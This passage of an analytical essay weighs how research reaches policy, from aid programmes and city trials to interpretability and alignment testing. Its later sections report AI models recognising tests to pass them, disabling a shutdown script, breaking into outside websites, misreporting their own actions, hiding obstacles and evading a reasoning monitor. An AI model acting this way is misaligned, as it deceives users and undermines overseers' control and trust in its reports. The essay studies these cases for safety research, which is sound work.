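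Comparing existing programmes with and without good theories of change would be misleading, because a team that writes a good one is probably careful in other ways. An agency could avoid this problem by choosing programmes at random. Suppose it chose 50 of its 100 programmes for a year of serious work on their theories, and this raised their success rate from the normal 50% to 60%. The agency would then expect about 30 successes in that group and 25 in the other. But even if the work had no effect, chance would produce a gap of five or more, in either direction, more than a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, the agency would need nearly 400 programmes in each group, far more than the 32 Initiatives CGIAR had.

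A study of whether plans change would be much cheaper. If 20 of the 50 programmes with a theory of change altered a major part of their plans within two years, and only 5 of the other 50 did, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. Independent reviewers could then read the reasons for each change and judge whether the evidence at the time supported it. These findings wouldn't prove that results improved. But a theory of change can't improve a programme without altering someone's decisions, so an agency that found no difference in plans could stop paying for the workshops.

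## Does research reach policy in a straight line?

Each of CGIAR's theories of change has a step at which people outside the network use its research. Anyone who funds research for governments relies on a similar step. In the usual account, known as the linear model of research uptake, researchers produce a finding, someone communicates it to the officials responsible, the officials adopt a policy because of it, and the policy improves people's lives.

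The model requires each step to happen because of the one before it. Suppose researchers in the nurse district show that abolishing clinic fees would raise the share of attended births from 40% to 50%. They send the health ministry a four-page brief, and a year later the ministry abolishes the fees. All four links seem to hold. But if the president had already promised free maternity care before an election, the women would have got free care without the research.

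In one common version of the model, researchers start the process. WestEd, an American education research organisation, describes a 1977 forum where much of the discussion implied a chain from research to dissemination to use. In the other common version, an official starts it. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the common picture of a decision-maker who has a question, searches for studies, weighs them and applies the answer. Both versions suggest that when research goes unused, there is a simple remedy, such as writing clearer briefs or teaching officials to look for them.

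### What officials do with research

Carol Weiss of Harvard spent many years studying how the US government used social research. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, she wrote that evaluators expect their findings to influence decisions and are often disappointed. She blamed this partly on a narrow idea of what counts as use.

Weiss's 1979 article, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises, distinguished seven meanings of the term. Two are versions of the linear model. Officials may also consult researchers alongside journalists, lobbyists and colleagues, with no single source settling the question. They may cite research to support a decision already made, or commission a study to put off deciding. Sometimes research and policy both follow the intellectual fashions of the time. Weiss thought the most frequent use was "enlightenment", in which ideas from many studies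 gradually change how officials see a problem, often without their knowing where the ideas came from.

In the nurse district, health officials might have thought that women gave birth at home because they didn't know the risks. Over fifteen years, training courses, conferences and newspaper articles might persuade them that cost and distance matter more. When the ministry then has money to spare, abolishing fees seems the obvious choice, although nobody there has read the trial. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career working to connect research and policy, thinks this kind of use is probably far more common than the direct kind. She draws on Weiss's point that officials turn to research more to understand a problem than to find its solution.

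Officials can even use research without knowing that it exists. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without realising that research supports it. The pupils may benefit even though no researcher has persuaded anyone in the district.

Weiss saw nothing improper in citing a study to justify a decision already made, as long as nobody distorted the study. If the president has promised free maternity care and the finance minister would rather build roads, the fee trial may help the health minister keep the money, and so save a policy it didn't produce.

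Enlightenment is plausible but hard to test. A team whose report nobody reads can always say that its ideas will spread in time. Showing that a body of research had enlightened anyone would require comparing the beliefs of officials who had encountered its ideas with those of similar officials who hadn't. Weiss also acknowledged that bad research can spread in the same way as good research, and called this "endarkenment".

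### Context, evidence and links

Many early studies of research use looked at US federal officials working on social policy, according to a National Academies review. In the early 2000s the think tank ODI studied research use in poorer countries. Emma Crewe and John Young's *Bridging Research and Policy* (2002) grouped the influences on uptake into context (politics and institutions), evidence (whether the research is credible and useful), and links (relationships between researchers and the people who might act on their work).

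An ODI case study from Kenya shows how context can outweigh evidence. From the 1980s, charities in the dry north trained herders to treat their neighbours' livestock, because few vets worked there. The scheme seemed to help, but the law reserved much of this work for qualified vets, and leading vets opposed any change. Favourable evidence accumulated for years while the practice remained illegal, and presenting that evidence better would have done little to overcome the vets' opposition.

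Court and Young reviewed 50 short case studies for ODI in 2003 and concluded that political context mattered most. Research was more likely to affect policy when officials wanted it and few powerful people objected. Their conclusion is sensible, but the framework explains past events more easily than it predicts new ones, because whatever happens to a study, someone can find a reason afterwards under one of the three headings. A research team would learn more by writing down who wants the answer and who will oppose it before sending the brief.

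Fred Carden's *Knowledge to Policy* (2009) draws on 23 case studies of research that Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) had funded in developing countries. Carden, who led evaluation at IDRC, sorted the cases by how receptive the government was. Some governments clearly wanted the research. Others were interested but had nobody to lead the work, or lacked the staff and money to act on the research. Some didn't yet care about the issue, and a few were indifferent or hostile to research. A brief might be enough for a government that is waiting for an answer, but a government without trained staff may need the researchers to stay and help.

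One of Carden's cases is the Tanzania Essential Health Interventions Project, which worked in two rural districts from the late 1990s. Household surveys showed which diseases did the most harm, and local health managers compared this with their spending. Malaria, for instance, was getting much less money than its share of the harm would justify. With a little extra funding, the managers changed their spending, and child deaths in the two districts fell by more than 40% in about five years.

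This success partly fits the linear model. But child mortality was also falling elsewhere in Tanzania, so the project can't explain the whole decline. It also had advantages that few research teams have. Tanzania's health ministry was a partner from the start, and reforms were giving districts more control over their health budgets. Without that control, the surveys would have been little use to district managers, because they couldn't have moved the money.

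### Downloads and credit

Critics of the linear model infer that uptake depends on whether officials want an answer, whether they get it while they are deciding, and whether they trust the person who brings it. If so, counts of briefs and downloads are weak evidence of influence. Five thousand students might download the fee trial while the one official who sets the fees hears about it from a former classmate. The team needs separate evidence that anyone changed a decision, just as it needs separate evidence for each level of a logframe.

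The critics also say that nobody can assign the credit for a policy to one study. The William T. Grant Foundation observes that research mixes with everything else officials hear, so it is difficult to isolate what determined their decision. The problem gets worse when several studies favour the same policy. Suppose the ministry will abolish fees once two sound studies support doing so, and three do. Without any one of them the ministry would still act, so no single study made a difference. If only two studies exist, removing either one would stop the policy, so each gets all the credit. Credit assigned this way adds up to zero in the first case and 200% in the second.

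This is a good argument against asking every research project to report "its" policy changes, but it concerns individual decisions. A doctor often can't say whether a particular patient would have recovered without a drug, yet a trial can show how many more patients recover with it. Researchers can likewise inform some officials and not others, then compare how many in each group change their policies.

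### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, did this with help from Brazil's national confederation of municipalities. The policy was a letter reminding people to pay their local taxes, which several randomised trials had found effective. In Peru, a simple reminder raised compliance by 10%, and a reminder that also mentioned that most people pay on time raised it by 20%.

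The experiment covered 1,818 newly elected and re-elected mayors at a convention in late 2016. Hjort and colleagues chose 881 at random and invited them to a session on raising tax revenue. An experienced local presenter spent 45 minutes explaining the trials, showing an example of the letter and taking questions, then handed out a brief. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

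In the control group, 32% of municipalities sent reminders. Attending the session raised the probability by about 10 percentage points, or a third. Only about 334 mayors attended, so that means about 34 additional municipalities sending reminders. This is a considerable effect for a short talk and a leaflet, and the strongest evidence here that presenting research directly to policymakers can change policy.

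The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. But other results fit the same explanation. The estimated effect was nearly the same when based on answers from finance officials, who had less reason than the mayors to exaggerate. Mayors who attended, and their tax staff, had more accurate beliefs about how well reminders work. The session had no detectable effect on the use of online purchasing systems, which it hadn't discussed.

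In a separate experiment on beliefs, researchers asked 764 officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality, then offered to sell them the result of a real trial. The officials paid an average of about $36 in lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. Those who saw a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it. They gave more weight to larger studies, though less extra weight than the difference in size seemed to justify. About a quarter didn't change their estimates at all.

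Together the experiments support the middle of the linear model. Officials wanted the findings, believed them to some extent, and sometimes acted on them. The evidence for the last link is weaker, because Hjort and colleagues couldn't observe whether people in these municipalities paid more tax. The study also can't show that the research itself persuaded the mayors. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a bare recommendation from the same trusted organisers might have worked as well. Reminder letters are also an easy policy to adopt, because they are cheap, simple to send and unlikely to anger anyone important.

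### American cities and their own trials

If a lack of information were the main obstacle to adopting a policy, cities that had tested it themselves should be the most likely to adopt it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019. The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services, had helped the cities test changes to letters, emails and other messages, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid fine. On average, the changes raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%.

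The trials had almost everything that critics of the linear model ask for. City staff helped design the messages, lawyers cleared them, and the evidence came from each city's own residents. Years later, 14 of the 15 staff members who mentioned the results still remembered them correctly. Yet the cities adopted the new wording after only 20 of the trials, or 27%.

Stronger evidence made surprisingly little difference overall. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of the rest. What mattered most was whether the city had already been sending some version of the message before the trial. Where it had, adoption was 67%; where the trial had introduced a new message, it was 12%. The published percentages also allow a count of adoptions by both features at once:

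| | Significant improvement in the trial | No significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **City already sent the message** | 9 of 10 adopted | 5 of 11 adopted |
| **Message was new** | 1 of 23 adopted | 5 of 29 adopted |

The linear model works quite well in the top row, where cities that were going to send a letter anyway usually chose the wording that had worked. In the bottom row, cities dropped 22 of the 23 messages that had clearly succeeded and sent nothing in their place. Both groups are small and cities weren't randomly assigned to them, but the gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city and controlled for other differences.

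Their explanation is organisational inertia. An existing letter is already scheduled and someone has the job of sending it, so changing its wording takes little effort. For a new letter to continue after its trial, someone has to take on the job of sending it. Printing and postage don't seem to be the main obstacle, since the gap was just as large for emails and other online messages.

DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers and people who worked in government or on similar trials, to predict the results. Their guess for the overall adoption rate, 32%, was close. But they expected existing messages to have an advantage of only 11 percentage points, and the actual advantage was 55. They also expected the size of a message's effect to matter much more than it did.

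This inertia reduced the benefit cities got from the research. If each effect had stayed the same over time, adopting every message with a positive result would have improved the targeted behaviour by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The actual adoptions improved it by 0.9 points, a third of that.

The study also offers Weiss some support. After 22% of the trials, city staff said they had used the idea elsewhere or run further trials of their own. One department stopped texting people about court hearings but now sends similar texts about citations. This wider use was more common when a trial had found a significant improvement, while having an existing message made no clear difference. Staff members' own reports are less reliable than copies of letters, but counting only direct adoptions would have missed this wider use.

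The Brazilian and American results are closer than they first appear. About one in ten of the mayors who attended the Brazilian session introduced reminders because of it, and American cities kept about one in eight of their new messages. The measures differ too much for a strict comparison, but neither result suggests that evidence alone usually gets a government to start something new. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session had more effect on the wording of letters in cities that already sent them. That estimate is very uncertain, though, and another interpretation fits the data about as well.

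### When a direct push works

Weiss wrote in her 1979 article that research could influence a decision directly only in an unusual combination of circumstances, including a well-defined decision, officials with the authority to make it, and clear findings that reach them in time and don't threaten strong political interests. The later experiments suggest that these circumstances are common enough to be worth looking for, at least in local government.

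A direct push is most likely to work when the measure is cheap and easy to describe. A mayor can understand a reminder letter in 45 minutes and copy it from a template. Abolishing clinic fees is also easy to describe, but the finance ministry would have to agree to replace the income clinics lose each year. Nobody has shown that a short session would persuade a government to make a change like that. In the beliefs experiment, officials who became more hopeful about the children's programme were willing to pay more for advice on running one, but with lottery tickets rather than the town's budget.

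Research findings also have to reach someone with the authority to act. Brazilian mayors have considerable personal control over local policy, but in the American cities, staff who had worked on a successful trial often had to persuade a superior to continue it. DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees, including those responsible for 25 trials whose promising results hadn't been adopted, what would help most. The employees ranked priority from decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and reminders last. One employee said that even staff who value evaluation will neglect it if their manager doesn't expect it. New leaders may also have no interest in the evidence, as Dean Karlan found at USAID in 2025.

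Finally, the measure should fit something the organisation already does. Michael Kremer and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019 among 41 innovations that USAID had funded, such as home solar systems and cookstoves. According to DellaVigna and colleagues, the innovations that used existing distribution networks were three times as likely to reach many people as those that had to build new ones. Using an existing network is also usually cheaper, so inertia may not be the only reason.

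These conditions help predict when officials will adopt a measure, but not whether they should. In China, ministries extended 54% of 633 policy experiments to the whole country, twice the adoption rate in the American cities. But officials often chose favourable places for the experiments, and local politicians put in extra effort to make them succeed, so the results were a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere. A government that readily adopts policies on weak evidence may do worse than one that is slow to adopt good policies.

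Researchers can consider existing routines when they design a trial. Suppose clinics in the nurse district already give every pregnant woman an appointment card, and a team wants to test whether telling women that a nurse is on duty at night brings more of them in. It could print the message on half of the cards or text it to half of the women. If the card works, the clinic only has to keep ordering the new version, but if the text works, someone has to collect telephone numbers and send messages every week after the researchers leave. The team may still have good reasons to test the text, but it should find out who would do this work before the trial starts.

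## Alignment research as a causal chain

Alignment researchers depend on developers to adopt their methods, as the staff who tested letters for American cities depended on their superiors. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is a good test case because its researchers have publicly debated for years how their findings are supposed to reduce risk.

The AI model behind a chatbot is a huge set of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. When the model processes text, it produces further numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the activations that match something a person would recognise, such as a city or an intention to flatter. If they could read these patterns reliably, they might detect a model that behaves well only when it is being watched.

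A finding of this kind takes six steps to benefit anyone outside the laboratory. The example in the table is invented.

| Step | Example | What must hold for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | Researchers find a pattern that appears when a model conceals a mistake | The pattern also appears in other models and in ordinary work |
| **Usable tool** | They build a detector that takes an hour to run | A developer hears of it, trusts it and has someone to run it |
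| **Adoption** | A developer runs the detector on every model before release | The detector still works on the newest model |
| **Flaw detected** | The newest model conceals mistakes in 5% of coding tasks | Managers believe the result and will accept a delay |
| **Decision changed** | The developer postpones the release and retrains the model | Retraining removes the flaw instead of hiding it from the detector |
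| **Harm avoided** | Fewer customers lose data through concealed mistakes | None |

Researchers control the first two steps, and the developer controls the next three. Alignment researchers use the aid agencies' phrase "theory of change", but none of the works discussed below compares such theories with logframes. The comparison is therefore only an analogy. Evidence from clinics and farms can suggest which links to check, but it can't show that those links are weak in AI. A fault counts as documented here if someone has recorded a case of it, argued if people have only given reasons to expect it, and unsupported otherwise.

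### The dispute over interpretability

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) lists 19 ways interpretability research might reduce the risk of a catastrophe. In some, a developer uses the tools directly, for instance to check a finished model and release it only if it seems safe. In others, the research influences people elsewhere. A clear example of a deceptive model might convince sceptics that the danger is real, and regulators could write better rules if they could inspect models.

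A year later, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went through the list and rejected most of it. His main objection was that other methods would usually do the same job better. To find out whether a model deceives people, he would prompt it in many ways and read its written reasoning before trying to decode its activations. He also thought interpretability might do harm by helping companies build more powerful models.

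By December 2025, Nanda was running the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act on their own. The team would now pick problems that mattered directly for safety, measure its progress on concrete tasks, and try the simplest methods first.

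This concedes a good deal to Segerie, but the team still thought a model's internals were worth studying. Its main example was Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

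A small team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to its awareness of being tested. Subtracting this "steering vector" while the model was running made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, and its rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

The case covers four of the six steps. Researchers had a finding, turned it into a tool, used it in a real audit and detected a flaw. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doesn't report that the 8% changed any decision about the model. It also mentions another possible explanation for the figure, which is that the vector contained concepts related to misbehaviour and subtracting it may have caused some of what the testers saw. The DeepMind team doubts this, but thinks researchers should check for it.

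Some researchers object to drawing the chain at all. Richard Ngo replied to Segerie that this was the wrong kind of reasoning for new science, because a breakthrough opens up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. A commenter on the DeepMind post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had the theories. Weiss's idea of enlightenment partly supports this objection.

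The DeepMind team accepted that this might be true and said its members disagreed about it. But it thought curiosity-driven work already attracted more people than its value justified, because researchers enjoy it. It suggested exploring for about two weeks, then checking whether the insights helped with any concrete task.

Ngo's argument is a reason to fund some research without asking for a causal chain, but it doesn't apply to a team that claims a particular use for its work. If researchers say that a detector will stop unsafe releases, a funder can reasonably ask who will run the detector and who can stop a release.

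### Jammed steps

Aid planners often put too many causes into too few rows of a logframe, and people who summarise alignment research do the same. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research programmes, gives the theory of change for pragmatic interpretability in one sentence: researchers apply their skills to concrete problems and rapidly develop tools that have "immediate, measurable impact on real-world safety issues". This leaves out the developer between the tool and the impact. Someone has to run the tool, believe the result and persuade a manager to act on it, all of which takes time.

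The early part of the chain can involve just as many steps. Segerie describes a well-known study in which researchers worked out why GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" as the next word in certain sentences. He estimated that explaining the full analysis would take a three-hour video, and the analysis still didn't show why those two names were the candidates in the first place. A chain that goes straight from a finding like this to a tool for auditing the largest models leaves out most of the work in between.

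Segerie also complained that nobody had said what the end product of interpretability research would look like. It might be a list of every concept in a model, a program that does the same thing as the model, or an explanation in plain words. Each would need different research and be useful to different people.

Jamming is therefore documented, at least in summaries. The *Shallow Review* entry is meant to be short, and the researchers it describes may have a fuller account. There is no evidence that jamming has led a team to choose the wrong project.

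Some researchers seem to have chosen their work before they had any causal chain in mind, which resembles what Gasper called a logic-less frame. Segerie says he took up interpretability because it suited his background in mathematics, "without asking too many questions". At one advanced training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. That summer, a workshop session organiser wrote *Impact stories for model internals*, an exercise to help researchers who were excited about the area think through exactly what they were aiming for. These are anecdotes from one year, and a project can prove useful even if its author found the reason afterwards.

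### Many routes through one gate

A logframe shows only one route to its goal. Nanda's list deliberately gives more than one, and he later wrote that it was better to keep many routes in mind than to plan backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change". The criticism that the field as a whole relies on a single route is unsupported.

But many of the routes on the list share a link, as the two routes in the nurse district did. A developer could use interpretability to audit a finished model, to monitor a model during training, or to improve the feedback a model learns from. All three routes depend on the developer using interpretability tools.

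Suppose that two teams are working on different tools, each with a 40% chance of succeeding technically. A developer has a 50% chance of being willing to adopt tools of this kind. Either route alone therefore has a 20% chance of success (0.4 × 0.5). If each team depended on a different developer, and the two developers decided independently, the chance that at least one route succeeds would be

1 − (1 − 0.2)² = 0.36, or 36%.

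But suppose that both teams depend on the same decision by the same developer. The chance that at least one tool works is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and the developer then has to be willing to use it:

0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32, or 32%.

The difference of four points is small, but it grows as researchers add more routes with the same odds.

| Number of routes | Each has its own adoption decision | All share one adoption decision |
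|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |

If all the tools depend on the same adoption decision, and the chance of adoption is 50%, the chance of success cannot exceed 50%, however many tools the researchers invent. For a funder who already supports five teams, adding a sixth would raise the chance of success by less than two percentage points, while raising the chance of adoption from 50% to 60% would raise it by about nine.

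Some entries on Nanda's list are best understood as ways to raise that chance. For example, companies might come to expect anyone releasing a model to inspect its internals first, or regulators might require it. Either change would make every working tool more likely to be used, but would reduce risk only if such a tool existed.

A small discussion group rated the 19 theories and put regulation second from last and cooperation between developers last. Nanda warned readers not to take these quick ratings seriously. The low ratings may still be fair, because such routes need many things to go right. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made this point about cooperation in the comments on the *Longlist*, and for that reason became more interested in using interpretability during training.

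Several companies build the most capable models, and they watch each other, so their adoption decisions are separate but not independent. If only one of them adopts a detector, the others' customers get no protection from it. Many routes in the list clearly share an adoption link, but nobody has measured how closely developers' decisions are related, so the size of the problem is still a matter of argument.

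### Assumptions that failed

The best-documented failure concerns the sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped it would let them read any activation. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on the method, and other groups also put considerable effort into it.

The team assumed that a classifier built from readable features would be more robust and so cope better with unfamiliar data. Researchers tested this and found it largely false. They also got poor results when they tried to use the features to make a model forget something. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the features did no better than simple steering, although they were developed partly to find cleaner directions for concepts.

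DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority but didn't call them useless. Researchers had used them to uncover a hidden goal that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model, and had used related tools to find that a model was planning ahead. The DeepMind team concluded that sparse autoencoders were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but didn't justify so much of the field's effort.

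The assumption that a detected flaw has been correctly diagnosed can fail too. Another DeepMind project investigated why Gemini, Google's model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down mid-task, which looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. A developer who assumed the model was resisting control would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

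Other assumptions are hard to test before they matter. One of Nanda's theories was that researchers might detect deception by looking for signs of it in parts of a model. Segerie answered with alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that a model that would seize power if it could may have no plans to do so until the chance arises, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plans for what to do in a jungle. If that is right, an inspector could examine every activation during testing and find no signs of deception. The objection rests on argument, and finding none in today's models wouldn't settle it.

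Alignment research therefore has documented cases of careless assumptions, although "careless" is harsh for a prediction that researchers wrote down and tested, which few of the aid projects in USAID's reviews did. But other teams may not publish such results. A long-standing critic of interpretability thanked Nanda for the post because "most people pivot quietly", and added that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

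### Side effects and feedback

The six-step chain includes only effects on safety, but the same research may also make AI more powerful. Segerie's examples include induction heads, parts of a model that detect a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before. He says understanding them helped people design better models. He also cites the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's prediction of the next word partway through its calculation. If the prediction is already settled halfway through, the model can stop early, which saves computing time.

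The evidence for this is thin. The paper Segerie cites on faster models uses a method very similar to the logit lens but doesn't mention it, so the idea may have arisen independently. His examples are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much either discovery sped up AI development.

Even a modest increase in the number of models released could cancel out an improvement in safety. Suppose a company releases three models a year, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident. A new tool cuts the chance to 1.5%, but the same research helps the company release four models a year. The expected number of accidents is 0.06 a year in both cases (3 × 0.02 and 4 × 0.015). The tool would look like a success in a results chain that showed only the fall from 2% to 1.5%.

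Researchers might also make a company overconfident. Segerie recalls spending five hours studying how induction heads work and then overestimating how much he understood. If managers make the same mistake about an audit, they may release a model they would otherwise have held back. This is also only an argument, since nobody has reported such a release.

A tool can lose its value because of how developers use it. When Nanda's group discussed using interpretability tools during training, he worried that the model would learn to pass the tool's checks, so a clean result would mean little. Others thought early use could steer training away from deceptive models. The group was just as divided about auditing a finished model, but there Nanda was the optimist and others were more doubtful. The table's last assumption is that retraining removes a flaw instead of hiding it, and whether that holds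 depends on who is right.

Feedback can also help, as when an accident leads to better tests. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, while working on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so in none, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

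Here a harm led to a new test, so the influence ran from the bottom of the table back to the top. In a change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, OpenAI cautioned that zero observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Adoption

In 2023 Segerie wrote that no interpretability technique was publicly known to be in use in a leading model on the market. He contrasted this with the safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion, which blocked any picture that was too similar to a concept on a banned list. The method was crude but easy to install, and interpretability had offered nothing more convenient. Several teams had also automatically labelled the individual units of image-recognition networks, but in his view their work hadn't changed how anyone made such systems safer.

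The Sonnet 4.5 audit has since shown that a developer will use interpretability before a release, though the audit concerned testing, not the product that customers use. But the field's reputation has been slow to change. In a position paper on making interpretability more practical, Hadas Orgad and colleagues write that people often see it as having little practical impact, for example in informing changes to models.

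Anthropic's case had several advantages. Lindsey's team worked at the company, so it had access to the model and didn't have to persuade an outside organisation to try the tool. The audit was already under way, and the testers had to solve a problem before they could finish it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of course, Nanda (2025) emphasised that simple steering had also worked better than more complex methods. The American cities likewise kept new wording mainly when they were already sending the letter.

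A university team with a complicated tool has none of these advantages. According to the DeepMind post, each extra layer of a method adds code, settings to choose and places for errors. It says of tools for working products, "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." This judgement comes from people inside a developer and is a better guide to adoption than a paper's citation count.

Designing research for adoption also has a drawback. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the work that survives will be whatever outperforms simpler methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A company that needs an answer before next month's release will tend to prefer such work. If the simple methods fail on future models, researchers may wish they had spent more time trying to understand models.

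Some written theories wrongly treat adoption as automatic, including the *Shallow Review*'s sentence and Nanda's early entry on audits, in which developers check a model and hold it back if they aren't confident. This isn't true of the whole field, since the DeepMind team chooses methods partly by whether anyone could use them. No one knows how often developers ignore a tool that works. To find out, someone would have to follow up successful safety methods, as researchers did with the 73 city trials, and ask each developer which ones it was using and why it had dropped the others.

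### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

Detecting a flaw can change a decision even when the change is expensive. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in the company's own alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

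Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

The second problem was partly a side effect of an improvement. Jain said that developers must balance keeping a model within its scope against avoiding "laziness", where the model gives up as soon as a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models and better at finishing demanding work without help. OpenAI was therefore giving up a more capable product just before its annual conference for software developers, whose business both it and Anthropic wanted. Mint called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

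None of the reports mentions interpretability. They describe tests of how the model behaved, so the case is evidence for alignment testing and for the later steps of the chain. It also supports Segerie's point that a developer can find serious flaws without looking inside a model. In logframe terms, interpretability wasn't necessary for finding this flaw. It might be necessary when a model recognises tests, as Sonnet 4.5 did, because such a model can pass them without being safe.

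OpenAI faced other pressures besides the tests. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face and used similar methods to reach the websites of the Australian government and the United Nations. A week before the decision, the company had paused training of its most capable models, and its chief executive had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. A year earlier, the same test results might have led to a quiet launch.

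A comparison with the previous model suggests that the test results did matter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, when the attack on Hugging Face was already public, after it had done well on the new test of staying within scope. Later that month, OpenAI held back a model that had become worse at the same kind of thing. More incidents came to light between the two decisions, which weakens the comparison. But if public alarm alone had been enough to delay a release, it would probably have delayed Astra too.

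The last step, from a changed decision to harm avoided, is much harder to confirm. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The public couldn't use GPT-6.1 Astra during those weeks, so the model couldn't deceive people or exceed their instructions, but nobody can count the accidents this prevented, if any.

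OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was dishonest about its own actions, and its replacement had a related weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. The summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether they improved on GPT-6.1 Astra.

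GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that a similar score now indicates less safety than before, because tests become more misleading as models improve. If he is right, the behavioural tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra will be less likely to catch the next model with the same flaw, and methods like the one Lindsey's team applied to Sonnet 4.5 will be more useful to developers.

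## Alignment research under targets and changing conditions

A causal chain for alignment research that is sound when a team draws it may be wrong a year later, because AI models and the companies that make them change quickly. Aid agencies turned logframes into "lock-frames" by sticking to outdated plans. They also used logframes to produce paperwork for funders, favored results that were easy to count, and gamed the figures. These problems could recur in alignment research, where teams are also under pressure to satisfy funders and raise scores.

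### A map drawn in 2024

Suppose that in the autumn of 2024 a foundation pays three teams to look for a way to train models not to deceive people. It assumes that each team has a 40% chance of success, because experiments are slow and experienced researchers are scarce. It also assumes a 50% chance that a developer will adopt a method that works, partly because a leading company has promised not to release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The chance that a developer ends up using a working method is

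(1 − 0.6³) × 0.5 ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

By the end of August 2026, both assumptions were out of date.

The supply of methods changed when AI agents began to do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each fault at once. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

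For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it.

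The difference in cost matters more to a funder. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them would reach that point for about $130, plus the cost of training the models. One researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200.

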